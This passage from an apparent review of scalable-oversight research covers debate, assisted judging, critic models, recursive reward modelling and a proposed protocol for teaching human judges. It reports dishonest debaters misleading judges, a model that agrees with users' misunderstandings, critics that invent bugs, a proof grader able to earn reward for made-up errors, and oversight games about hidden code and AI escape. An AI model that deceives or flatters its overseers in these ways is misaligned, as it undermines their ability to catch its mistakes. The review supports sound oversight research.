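This raises 60% to 65% but lowers 40% to 35%. In the groups where most members started with the false general view, even the weighted vote was right only 44.4% of the time after the debate.

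Discussing the case didn't make human judges more accurate either. After a debate, 127 judges talked in small groups with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy stayed at about 62 to 63%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

Discussion can make a panel of AI judges less accurate. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some given true beliefs and some false ones, judges in the minority often gave in. When the panel had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of seven judges from different models, each with its own persona, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers changed the models and personas together, so either could be responsible.

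### When an opponent works like a refutation text

A debate gives the judge all the parts of a refutation text together if one side states the judge's misconception and the other says that it is wrong and explains why. Suppose the judge believes that antibiotics cure colds. The dishonest debater points out that many patients feel better within days of starting antibiotics. The honest one answers that colds usually clear up within days anyway, and that antibiotics don't act on cold viruses.

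Debate can correct a judge's mistaken belief only if the debaters bring it up. Suppose a judge who thinks antibiotics help with colds has to decide which of two clinics gives better care, and only one prescribes them for colds. Both sides could argue about waiting times and never mention the prescriptions, and the judge would still count them in that clinic's favour. Such a debate is like the two-sided texts that did less well than refutation texts, because it presents two cases without challenging the mistaken idea.

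Even when a debater directly challenges a judge's mistaken belief, the judge may not learn where their own reasoning failed. Two AI models rated the tactics in the debates that Rahman and colleagues ran. Both detected conflicting evidence in about two thirds of cases, but they agreed that a debater had pointed out an inconsistency or fallacy in only 7 to 8%. A judge who sees conflicting evidence learns that somebody disagrees with them, but if they trust their belief, they can attribute the evidence to a bad study.

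The explanation also has to rest on something the judge accepts. "Antibiotics don't act on viruses" will persuade a judge who knows that viruses and bacteria are different, but it sounds like a quibble to one who thinks of both as germs. The dishonest debater can reply that a medicine that kills germs will obviously help. In that case a skill gap underlies the misconception, and the honest debater would have to teach some biology before the refutation could work, within a word limit and against an opponent who gains if the lesson fails.

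## Whether help from an assistant makes up for what the judge does not know

Recursive reward modelling relies on the judge's assistant to make up for what the judge doesn't know. Unlike an honest debater, the assistant has no opponent arguing against it. In most experiments, people did better with help, but mainly on the questions where the assistant was right.

### Sandwiching

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed testing oversight methods on tasks where an AI model's ability is "sandwiched" between that of most people and that of experts. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed this into an experimental design. Non-experts try to get expert-level work out of the model using any method that doesn't involve help from experts or anything experts have written. Experts grade the results only at the end. If non-experts can reliably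 match the experts, and know when they have done so, the same method might work on a model whose output no expert can grade.

Their own experiment was a simplified version. Participants chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model, and the researchers marked the answers with existing answer keys. One group answered exam questions from MMLU. The other answered questions about QuALITY stories, with five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story. The model had the full text. Each group had five people, and each person answered 100 questions with the model and 100 without.

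| | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Best result from the model alone | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Confidence-weighted vote of people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Individual participants closed about 55% of the gap to expert accuracy on exam questions and 63% on stories, calculated with the formula that Khan and colleagues used for hidden stories.

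These figures leave out one participant from each group, who scored 84% and 89% without help. Bowman and colleagues left them out because people who scored that high already had what the model could supply. They acknowledge that excluding them makes it harder to notice cases where help fails. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, so they could find out which ways of using the model worked. Someone supervising a model on questions without an answer key would not have that advantage.

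On exam questions, people's average confidence rose from 54% without the model to 80% with it, and they went from slightly underrating their accuracy to slightly overrating it. When the group's combined vote had a confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

Participants found ways to use the model without trusting its answers. Some asked for definitions and individual facts before mentioning the question. Others asked about each option separately, restarting the conversation each time, to see whether the model contradicted itself. They still sometimes accepted plausible but false claims because they knew too little to check them. The model also tended to agree with participants' misunderstandings, which a judge could easily take as confirmation.

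### Written criticism

A judge in a chat has to think of useful questions, but an assistant can list the faults in a piece of work without being asked about them. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model to do this for summaries of short texts. Reviewers listed every fault they could find in a summary, with or without eight AI-written criticisms to draw on. Some summaries were deliberately misleading, and their writers had recorded the flaw they planted.

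Reviewers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the model's criticisms. The writers judged 73% of the unassisted reviewers' criticisms valid and 71% of the assisted reviewers', so the assisted reviewers were not just accepting whatever the model suggested. But they still missed more than half of the planted flaws. They could also read and understand the original text, so the assistant made up more for limited attention than for missing expertise.

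Saunders and colleagues found that a model could sometimes recognise a bad summary without explaining what was wrong with it, and that larger models did not clearly close this gap. An assistant may therefore fail to put into words knowledge that would help the judge.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), the reviewers sometimes lacked knowledge as well as attention. They were OpenAI contractors with a median of five years' Python experience. They reviewed AI-written programs in which other contractors had hidden bugs, and typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. CriticGPT, a critic model trained mostly on programs with planted bugs, caught many more of the hidden bugs than the reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the reviewers' shorter comments, then to gaps in their knowledge, such as unfamiliar code libraries,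 and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

### Invented flaws

CriticGPT also reported nonexistent and trivial bugs more often than people did. Critics that invented more bugs tended to catch more real ones too, because a longer list is more likely to contain both. Developers can adjust the length of the list, but McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance between catching real bugs and inventing false ones would help raters most.

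When contractors started from CriticGPT's draft, their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs. They often deleted its comments but seldom added new ones. Reviewers need to recognise false comments to delete the right ones, and these contractors often could because they were programmers.

The people who rated the critiques had a description of a real bug in each program. Without such a description, raters agreed with one another less. McAleese and his co-authors warn that raters may struggle to validate a critique that makes obscure claims. A judge who trains an assistant on unfamiliar work would have to rate critiques without a description of a known bug.

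Training can encourage a model to invent flaws. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that learned to grade mathematical proofs by matching experts' scores. It could earn full reward for giving a bad proof the right score even if the errors it listed didn't exist. The developers therefore trained another model to check whether the listed errors existed and justified the score. That model also depends on a person or another system to identify which listed errors are real.

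### When the assistant is wrong

An assistant can be safer to rely on when people see less of its reasoning. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check whether sentences generated by Google's Gemini models were accurate. A fact-checking model searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. The researchers varied how much of this the raters saw and looked closely at 280 sentences on which the model had low confidence.

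When raters saw only the search results and quotations, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the model's verdict was right. Where the verdict was wrong, their accuracy rose from 61.5% to 64.0%, a difference that could be chance. When they also saw the model's reasoning and verdicts, they reached about 85% where the verdict was right but did significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong, even though the instructions warned them several times that the assistant could mislead.

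One group saw two sets of evidence and reasoning, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. This simple form of debate neither helped nor hurt. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored it.

By a later round, the same pool of raters had become more accurate with practice. The quotations no longer helped them, and seeing the full output with a confidence score made them less accurate. This looks like the expertise reversal effect, although the researchers did not test whether redundant explanation caused it.

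Quotations mainly supply information the judge lacks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) included questions that also require expertise, such as graduate-level science. Laypeople saw the two answers GPT-5-mini rated most likely, with short explanations. On the questions where the model was least confident, this help raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the model alone.

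Most of the gain came from questions the model had answered correctly, where people improved by 17.4 points. On questions it got wrong, they improved by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. They also tended to fixate on the model's first suggestion and discount its other suggestion, even when the other was right. They ended up about as accurate as the model, which helps someone who needs an answer but does very little for a judge whose job is to catch the model's mistakes.

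### Five pairs of AI models

Elasky and colleagues give the most detailed account of when a critic helps a weaker judge. They used 976 competitive-programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require working out the rule that transforms one grid into another. A stronger model proposed a solution, and the same model, acting as critic, then assessed whether it was right. The proposer and critic argued for two rounds before a weaker model gave its verdict. In the consultancy condition, the proposer argued for its solution without a critic. The experiment did not hide any information from the judge or require the stronger model to defend an answer it considered wrong.

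The gains below are in macro-F1. For wrong solutions, F1 is

F1 = 2h / (2h + m + f)

where h is the number of wrong solutions the judge rejects, m the number it accepts, and f the number of correct solutions it rejects. Macro-F1 averages this with the equivalent score for correct solutions. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking before a correct verdict, instead of only summarising what the speakers said. Each range covers a version with rebuttals and a version without.

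| Debater / judge | Task | Solved alone (debater / judge) | Debate's gain over consultancy | Judge checked in consultancy | Judge checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 points | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 | 98–100% | 100% |
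| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 | 61–67% | 25–53% |

Debate helped in the top three pairs and made no significant difference in the other two. When the judge was given simpler instructions, the gain for the first pair shrank to 7.3 points, which Elasky and his co-authors consider the safer estimate. In the pairs where debate helped, the judge's rate of accepting wrong solutions fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while its rate of rejecting correct ones barely changed.

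The paper argues that a critic is useful only if it can tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge can by reading the solution alone, and if the judge treats its criticism as a claim to check. In the two judge-critic pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling them apart. The judges in these pairs also checked much less once a critic was present, and tended to report the critic's disagreement as testimony, much as a novice might cite an expert.

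In all five pairs, the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them. It solved 60–74% of the problems and judged 76–91% of solutions correctly. The theoretical case for recursive reward modelling depends on checking being easier than producing, and this was true even where debate failed. Success depended on whether the critic could check solutions better than the judge already could.

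Rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. In the pairs that benefited, judges who saw only the proposer's solution and the critic's first statement agreed with judges of full debates 94–99% of the time. Adding a second consultant didn't produce the same gain on the code problems, so the benefit there came from independent criticism, not from extra text. Elasky and colleagues measured only verdicts, so rebuttals could still be useful in training.

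Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the three that benefited were also the most capable. Both conditions held in those three pairs and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show that both are necessary. A critic no better than the judge would be enough to explain why the other two pairs didn't benefit, whether or not the judge checked anything. The checking rates for code also come from small samples of transcripts.

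In the pairs that benefited, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's, so a judge that copied the critic would have scored about the same. These critics were free to give their own assessments and rarely invented objections, so the experiment doesn't show whether checking would protect a judge from a misleading critic.

### What a novice needs to check a criticism

An example from McAleese and colleagues shows that the way a critic explains a fault can matter a lot. A program should open only files inside a folder called `/safedir`, so it checks whether the file's full path starts with those characters. CriticGPT's critique was that someone could get round this check with a similarly named folder or a symlink.

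Anyone can check the objection about names if the critic gives an example, such as the path `/safedir2/passwords`, which starts with `/safedir` but leads to a different folder. The objection about symlinks is harder to check because the judge has to know that a symlink is an entry in one folder that points to a file somewhere else, and that the program would follow it. A critic could also falsely claim that the program leaves the file locked after it closes. To a novice, this sounds as plausible as the objection about symlinks.

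A criticism is easiest to check when it gives a specific case whose result the judge can work out. The useful critics in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues often supplied one, such as an input that makes a program fail or an example grid that breaks the proposed rule. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, yet it benefited from these criticisms. Testing a rule against a grid takes far less skill than discovering the rule, and a person with no special training could do it.

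The results on code are harder to apply to people who can't program. Even the weakest judge solved 52% of the programming problems, so every judge could follow the critic's terms. A model can also easily trace a program line by line, while a tired or hurried person may accept the critic's claims without checking them. The closest evidence from people comes from pilot studies with non-programmers at New York University, but these were too small, and their AI debaters too poor at lying, to settle the question.

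Developers could test human judges by mixing invented criticisms with real ones. If judges reject a solution equally often after both kinds, they are following the critic without checking its claims.

### Criticising the criticism

Someone who can't check a criticism might still be able to judge between two critics. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), Wen, Lou and colleagues tested this with 32 graduates in China. Participants answered questions themselves or compared two answers, two critiques of those answers, or two critiques of the critiques. At every level they also gave their own final answer.

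| Share of right answers | School maths, work by other participants | Harder school maths, work by Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Answering alone | 66.3% | 43.8% |
| Comparing answers | 82.5% | 68.8% |
| Comparing critiques | 90.6% | 70.3% |
| Comparing critiques of critiques | 93.8% | 65.6% |

When participants judged one another's work, accuracy rose at every level. Some of the gain came from seeing more attempts at the question. A majority vote reached 91.2% with about as much work as the last level, so the last level's advantage over the vote was less than two questions out of 64.

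On the AI model's work, most of the improvement came from seeing its answers, and scores fell at the last level. The drop amounts to three questions out of 64 and could be chance, but people at that level scored only 1.6 points higher than the AI critiques they were reading. When the work is too hard for the judge, more layers of criticism may leave the judge doing little more than following the critics.

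### When the ability gap grows

Help that works across a small difference in ability may fail across a large one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had AI models of different strengths play four games in which one side oversees the other. They gave the models Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. If the overseer has rating G in a game and its opponent has rating H, the overseer wins with probability

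p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time. The researchers also measured each model's general ability by its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They could then estimate how performance in each game changes with general ability.

More capable judges did better in debate. But more capable debaters did not beat the judge more often, because each debater faces an equally strong opponent. In a game about hidden code, the model that planted a fault gained more from extra ability than the model looking for it.

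Engels and colleagues then estimated what happens when oversight proceeds in steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so with n steps the overall chance is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Adding intermediate overseers narrows the capability gap at each step, but each added step can also fail. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point Elo advantage in the oversight game over an opponent of equal general ability, and that game ratings rise point for point with general ability. If it directly oversees a model 400 points more capable, the two sides are evenly matched and it succeeds half the time. With one model halfway between them, each overseer has a 200-point advantage and succeeds 76% of the time, so both steps succeed 58% of the time. With four equal steps, each succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only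 52% of the time.

Even with the best number of steps, the estimated success rates at a 400-point gap in general ability were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the social deduction game Mafia, 10.0% for finding hidden code and 9.4% for stopping an AI system's escape in a simulation. Debate's rate is only 1.7 percentage points above what a judge would score by flipping a coin, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games.

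These are projections from single games between models told to play adversarially; the researchers did not train a chain of overseers. The formula also treats the steps as independent, but Engels and his co-authors note that in practice an error at one step could make later errors more or less likely.

### How one error reaches the next level

In recursive reward modelling, each assistant learns from the judge's verdicts and then influences later ones. Suppose the judge believes that longer survival after diagnosis proves that cancer screening saves lives. The judge is training A₁ to review medical statistics. A₁ writes two reviews of a report that relies on survival rates. One explains lead-time bias and the other praises the report's evidence. The judge prefers the praise, and A₁ learns to accept such claims.

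A₂ writes medical reports, and A₁ helps the judge evaluate them. A₁ says the statistics are sound, so the judge looks only at whether the conclusions are clear and useful. Reports citing survival rates earn more reward than reports citing death rates, so A₂ learns to cite survival rates more often.

A₃ plans a health budget, and A₂ helps the judge evaluate the plan, telling the judge that the case for more screening is strong. When training A₁, the judge had at least read a correct explanation of the mistake before rejecting it. Now the judge sees only the budget and A₂'s favourable assessment. Neither mentions when patients were diagnosed, so neither contains anything that could prompt the judge to reconsider.

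A judge's misconception is more dangerous than an occasional slip, because it pushes every verdict on the subject in the same direction, while a slip will usually be outweighed by other verdicts in training. McAleese et al. similarly worry that critics may remove some human biases from the training data but add consistent new ones.

When errors share a cause, the success rates of separate steps can't simply be multiplied. If three steps each succeed 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three succeed about 73% of the time. If they all fail on the same tenth of questions, all three succeed 90% of the time. But they will fail on those questions every time, and adding overseers who share that weakness won't help.

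An assistant can also mislead the judge by leaving something out. In another part of their experiment, Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split each question into an average of about nine smaller ones and pass those it was unsure of to people. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long stories but lowered it by 41.7 points on graduate-level science, though the science figure comes from very few questions.

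The assistant's help made no difference on tasks about spotting deception. In some of these, people had to decide whether an AI system was behaving suspiciously in a conversation. When the conversation was about gardening, GPT-5-mini produced subtasks about gardening advice. None of them concerned the system's behaviour, so a judge could answer every subtask correctly without considering whether the system was behaving suspiciously.

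*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* suggests having one agent propose how to divide an evaluation while another looks for missing parts. It also suggests using several assistants together, or training assistants to look for and correct one another's mistakes. These measures should catch many scattered errors, but they are less likely to catch the judge's misconception about screening if every assistant learned from that judge.

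The paper also suggests using later real-world results as feedback on how an evaluation was divided. In the screening example, a death rate that stays flat for ten years would be evidence against the judge's belief, and it wouldn't depend on any assistant's opinion. But that evidence would arrive only after A₃'s budget had been in use for a decade.

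## How a protocol could stage explanation for a judge

The judge who trained A₁ read a correct account of lead-time bias and still preferred the review that praised survival rates. A short lesson on what survival rates measure, given before the first verdict, might have prevented that mistake in all three assistants. Staging an explanation means deciding what to teach a judge before and during the arguments, in what order, and who should teach it. Education researchers have tested several ways to order and pace a lesson, but the students in those studies had little reason to distrust the teacher.

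### Terms and parts before the argument

Mayer, in *Pre-training Principle*, describes a narrated animation about car brakes. Viewers have to learn what the piston, the brake tube and the wheel cylinders are and what states each can be in. They also have to work out how a change in one part changes the next. Pre-training teaches the names and states of the parts beforehand, so viewers can concentrate on cause and effect during the animation. In all five tests that Mayer reports, people with pre-training did better at solving new problems, with a median effect size of d = 0.85. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, the average person with pre-training outscored about 80% of those without it.

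In the dispute about cancer screening, pre-training could teach the judge two definitions that favour neither side: a survival rate is measured from diagnosis, and a death rate covers everyone in the region.

Knowing the terms doesn't solve the problem of element interactivity, since the judge still has to hold nine parts in mind at once. In four experiments, Sweller, Pollock and Chandler (2002), in *Assimilating complex information*, taught complex material in two phases. Learners first studied isolated elements, one after another, and then saw the full explanation. A comparison group saw the full explanation in both phases. Only some groups of learners did better when they began with the isolated elements.

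A protocol that teaches the parts separately should also show how they fit together before the debate begins. Otherwise a dishonest debater could offer to combine them for the judge.

### From worked examples to unaided checking

A worked example shows a problem with every step of its solution. Novices often learn more from studying worked examples than from attempting the problems themselves, but eventually they have to solve problems alone. *From Studying Examples to Solving Problems* (Renkl, Atkinson and Maier, 2000) proposed gradually removing steps from the examples, a method called fading. The learner reads one complete solution, supplies the last step of the next, then the last two steps of another, and finally solves a whole problem.

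They tried this in two ninth-grade physics classes in Germany. The same teacher gave each class a 45-minute lesson on the cost of running electrical devices, and students in both classes had to supply half the solution steps. One class had fading, while the other alternated between complete examples and whole problems. Two days later, the fading class scored 79% on problems with the same structure, and the other class scored 62%. On problems with a different structure, the scores were 36% and 21%, a difference that could be due to chance.

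The classes had only 20 and 15 students, and the teacher was one of the researchers. But fading also helped with similar problems in a laboratory experiment where the researchers randomly assigned 54 psychology students to the two methods. Students with fading made fewer errors while practising, and Renkl and colleagues' analysis suggests this accounts for the benefit.

The best pace depends on what the learner already knows. Reisslein, Sullivan and Reisslein (2007), in *Learner Achievement and Attitudes under Different Paces of Transitioning*, gave 235 first-year engineering students a 12-question test on electrical circuits and divided them into three levels. A week later, each student practised with slow fading, fast fading or no worked examples. Everyone solved 12 steps unaided. On later problems like those they had practised, students with low pretest scores did best with slow fading,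 and students with high scores did better with fast fading or no worked examples. A short test was therefore enough to choose a better pace for each group, at least in this subject.

Support can also change during practice. *The Expertise Reversal Effect and Worked Examples in Tutored Problem Solving* (Salden, Aleven and colleagues, 2010) reports a laboratory and a classroom experiment in which students learned more when software withdrew support according to each student's understanding than when it followed a fixed schedule. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* describes a similar result with learning journals, where students whose writing prompts gradually disappeared as they improved did better than students who kept them.

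A judge needs to practise checking arguments. A complete example could show a reviewer asking what a survival rate measures, finding out when the patients were diagnosed, comparing the death rates and reaching a verdict. A second example could stop before the verdict, and a third before the comparison of death rates.

### Cases before the explanation

All these methods begin by telling the learner something. *A Time for Telling* (Schwartz and Bransford, 1998) argues that novices are often not ready for this. Anyone understands the sentence "The dressmaker used the scissors to cut the cloth", but few people could draw the right scissors. A dressmaker's shears have an off-centre blade that rests on the table, and one finger hole is larger than the other. Someone who compares them with barber's and nail scissors will notice such features and can then understand an explanation of their purpose.

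Schwartz and Bransford tested the idea with 36 second-year college students who had never taken a psychology course. The topic was how people remember familiar events, such as a visit to the doctor. Some students spent 80 minutes looking for patterns in simplified data from real experiments and then heard a 30-minute lecture. Others summarised a textbook chapter before the same lecture. The rest looked for patterns in both sessions and heard no lecture. A week later, everyone predicted the results of a new experiment.

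| First session | Second session | Share of possible predictions made |
|---|---|---|
| Compared cases | Heard the lecture | 43.8% |
| Summarised a chapter | Heard the lecture | 14.6% |
| Compared cases | Compared cases again | 16.7% |

The students needed both the cases and the explanation. In a similar experiment, graduate students who had compared cases missed some ideas in the data and only read about them afterwards. They applied 44% of these ideas in their predictions, whereas students who had summarised a chapter applied 11% of the ideas missing from their summaries.

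The study also suggests that a true-or-false test could pass many judges who can't apply what they have learned. In the first experiment, students recognised true and false statements about the concepts with 93% accuracy, whether they had analysed the relevant cases or only read about them. But when they had to predict results, they mostly used the concepts whose cases they had analysed.

*Learning Through Case Comparisons* (Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn, 2013) combined 57 experiments and found that comparing cases improved learning by an average of half a standard deviation over other methods. The benefit tended to be larger when learners heard the general principle after comparing the cases.

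This evidence seems to conflict with pre-training. Schwartz, Chase and colleagues (2011), in *Practicing versus inventing with contrasting cases*, warn that telling adolescents about procedures and concepts before they solve physics problems can keep them from learning the underlying structure. A protocol could compromise by teaching names first and principles later. A judge could learn what "survival rate" and "death rate" mean, then compare a region where screening raised survival and deaths fell with one where screening raised survival but deaths did not fall. After she has tried to explain the difference, the lesson could introduce lead-time bias and overdiagnosis. Pre-training in Mayer's sense covers only the names and characteristics of the parts, so this order is compatible with both findings, though neither tests it.

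### Learning from wrong arguments

A judge also needs to recognise bad arguments, so it seems natural to include some in the lesson. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, November 2025) combined 177 effect sizes from 42 papers that compared erroneous examples with correct examples or problem-solving. Erroneous examples helped slightly (g = 0.136). If scores follow a bell curve, the average learner who studied them outscored about 55% of those who didn't.

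The benefit was larger when the lesson explained the errors or prompted learners to explain them. A protocol that only showed judges failed arguments would probably gain little. It should also include an explanation of where and why each argument fails, as a refutation text does for a misconception. These experiments measured learning in general, so the effect on a judge's ability to catch a deliberate falsehood could be larger or smaller.

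### When the advisers resolve the dispute themselves

A protocol can leave a weak judge less to decide instead of teaching the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a method in which two AI models with different answers try to reach agreement. At each turn, both models identify the crux, the premise or step their disagreement depends on. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge reads the exchange and answers the question. In the debates used for comparison, neither model could change its answer.

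Jiang and colleagues used 620 expert-level questions on which exactly one of the two models was initially right. The table shows the average accuracy of two weaker judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| Advisers | Judge alone | Separate advice from both | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% |
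| Both pairs | 19.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% |

The judges' accuracy after debate was about the same as random guessing between the two answers. Resolution did better overall, but with GPT-4o and Claude it did worse than giving the judge separate advice from both models.

For that pair of advisers, Jiang and colleagues also added GPT-4 as a stronger judge and ranked the judges by unaided accuracy. Resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. They left out the other pair because its judges hardly differed in ability.

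This resembles the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps novices hinders people who know more, but it probably has a different cause. The advisers reached agreement on at least 96% of questions, and GPT-4o-mini then adopted the agreed answer at least 99.5% of the time, so accuracy depended almost entirely on the advisers. A better judge can get more out of a debate but has little to add once the advisers agree, which could produce the same pattern without redundant explanation hindering the judge. The differences are also small and come from a single pair of models.

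A judge who nearly always accepts the answer both advisers agree on offers little protection when that answer is wrong. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap. They assume that the advisers generally reason honestly, and they did not train any models on the judges' verdicts. Such training could teach two copies of a model to agree on whatever the judge will accept.

The crux may still be useful in an adversarial debate. If both sides say early on what their dispute depends on, a teacher knows which concepts the judge will need. For example, a judge who is about to hear an argument over lead-time bias needs to understand that concept but doesn't need a course in oncology.

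### Who should teach

A debater who teaches the judge can slant the lesson without saying anything false. The side defending the screening programme could give a clear, accurate lesson on survival rates, with three examples of patients saved by early treatment. By the time its opponent mentioned death rates, the judge would already be used to thinking about screening in terms of survival rates, and death rates would seem unimportant.

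An honest expert can teach badly too, because experts often misjudge how much laypeople know. To study the effects of this, psychologists paired 45 advanced computer science students with 45 laypeople. The laypeople asked their partners six written questions about the internet. Each expert saw an assessment of the layperson's knowledge, but for two thirds of the pairs the researchers had shifted it two points up or down on a six-point scale.

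Experts adjusted their explanations to the information they saw about the layperson's knowledge. Those who overestimated it used almost 20 technical terms on average, compared with 11 among those who underestimated it, though the length of the explanations hardly changed. Laypeople whose expert had accurate information improved by 8.5 points on an 18-point test, while those whose expert overestimated or underestimated their knowledge improved by 6.2 and 6.4 points. So a teacher who assumes, to be safe, that the judge knows nothing may hinder learning as much as one who assumes the judge knows too much.

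The laypeople's questions gave some sign of the problem. Those whose expert overestimated their knowledge asked an average of 2.4 questions about words or statements they hadn't understood, compared with 0.7 when the expert had accurate information. A protocol could count such questions and simplify the lesson when there are many.

Misconceptions need separate attention. Jucks, Brummernhenrich and colleagues report in *Diagnosis and repair?* that, in earlier research, tutors and expert advisers generally failed to notice how a layperson's understanding differed from the correct one. When they did notice, they tended to state the right information without explaining what was wrong with the layperson's idea. A teacher should therefore receive the judge's pretest answers as well as the score.

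A **neutral teacher**, such as a person or a model with no stake in the verdict, can adapt the lesson to those answers. But neutrality is hard to guarantee. A copy of the debaters' model may share their errors, and a teacher trained on the same judge's approval has an incentive to please the judge. The judge also can't check the teacher, which is the same problem that consultancy has.

**Outside material**, such as a textbook chapter that predates the dispute, wasn't written to favour either debater. But it can't adapt to the judge, and somebody still has to choose the chapter. For new research, there may be no textbook.

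A protocol could give the judge a **lesson that both debaters accept**, letting each side strike out statements that would unfairly help the other. But a dishonest debater has an incentive to strike out the concept that exposes its argument. And if both debaters learned the same falsehood in training, their agreement is little evidence that the lesson is accurate.

Tossing the coin after the debaters agree on the lesson could reduce the first of these problems. If they have seen the question and both possible answers but don't yet know which answer each will defend, a slant that favours one answer is as likely to hurt a debater as to help it. This wouldn't work in the version of debate where a model defends its own solution, because it knows its side from the start. There, outside material could settle any statement that the two sides can't agree on, and a neutral teacher could adapt the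 wording without changing the content.

### A protocol assembled from these methods

The following protocol combines the methods. Researchers have tested most of the ingredients separately, usually on students, but the combination is untested.

1. **Pretest.** The judge answers a few questions that require using the relevant concepts, such as predicting a result. Some are there to reveal common misconceptions. The judge's answers go to whoever prepares the lesson.
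2. **Agreed lesson.** Before the coin toss, the debaters list the concepts that their dispute is likely to depend on and agree on what to teach. The lesson introduces the terms, then the separate parts, then contrasting cases and finally the principle that explains them. If the pretest revealed a misconception, the lesson states it and refutes it.
3. **Practice.** The judge assesses short arguments whose correctness is known, with support that fades as she improves. After each one she learns the answer, and if the argument was wrong, she reads why. She then assesses a fresh set without help, which gives her score.
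4. **Abstention.** If her score is below a set level, she gives no verdict, and the question goes to a specialist or produces no reward.
5. **Debate.** Otherwise the debate begins, with support that depends on her score. A judge who barely passed might get a glossary and a partly completed check, while a judge with a high score would see only the arguments.

The score has to separate good judges from lucky or lenient ones. Suppose the final set contains ten correct and ten wrong arguments, and a judge passes by accepting at least eight of the correct ones and rejecting at least eight of the wrong ones. The table shows how often judges of different ability would pass, assuming that each judge is equally accurate on correct and wrong arguments and makes errors independently.

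| Judge's true accuracy | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.3% |
| 70% | 15% |
| 90% | 86% |

A judge who accepts everything always fails. But twenty arguments are too few to measure accuracy precisely, since one in seven judges with 70% accuracy passes and a similar share of very good judges fails. Developers could use a longer test when a wrong verdict would do serious harm.

The judge decides whether to abstain before the debate starts, so debaters can't win by making a weak judge feel confident. But they may still move the argument to a concept the lesson didn't cover. If they do, the judge should be able to pause for another lesson or withdraw.

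### A non-programmer and a loop

Suppose a function is meant to add up the first n prices in a list, and two debaters disagree about whether it works. The judge has never programmed.

```
total = 0
i = 0
while i < n - 1:
    total = total + prices[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The program has an off-by-one error. It repeats a step one time too few, so it leaves out the last of the n prices. Researchers can be certain of the answer by running the code, which makes this a convenient test case.

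In the pretest, the judge sees short pieces of code and predicts what each will produce. Asked about `total = total + 5`, she replies that no number can equal itself plus five. She is reading the equals sign as she would in algebra, where it means that the two sides are equal. The lesson explains that this reading is wrong in this language, where the sign is an instruction to work out the right-hand side and store the result under the name on the left.

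The lesson then introduces the words "list", "position", "loop" and "condition". It teaches separately that positions start at 0, that `<` excludes equality, and that the program checks the condition before each round. It then shows two loops that print names from the guest list Ana, Ben, Cal, Dia. The loops differ only in their conditions. The one with `i < 2` prints Ana and Ben, and the one with `i <= 2` prints Ana, Ben and Cal. The judge tries to work out why the results differ before she reads that positions 0 and 1 satisfy both conditions and position 2 satisfies only the second.

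The judge practises by tracing other programs in a table. The first table is complete, the next lacks its last row, and by the fourth she fills in everything herself. She also reads arguments about programs, some of them wrong. The wrong ones should contain several kinds of error, or she may just learn to suspect that every loop stops early. On the final set, she accepts nine of the ten correct arguments and rejects eight of the ten wrong ones, which is enough to continue.

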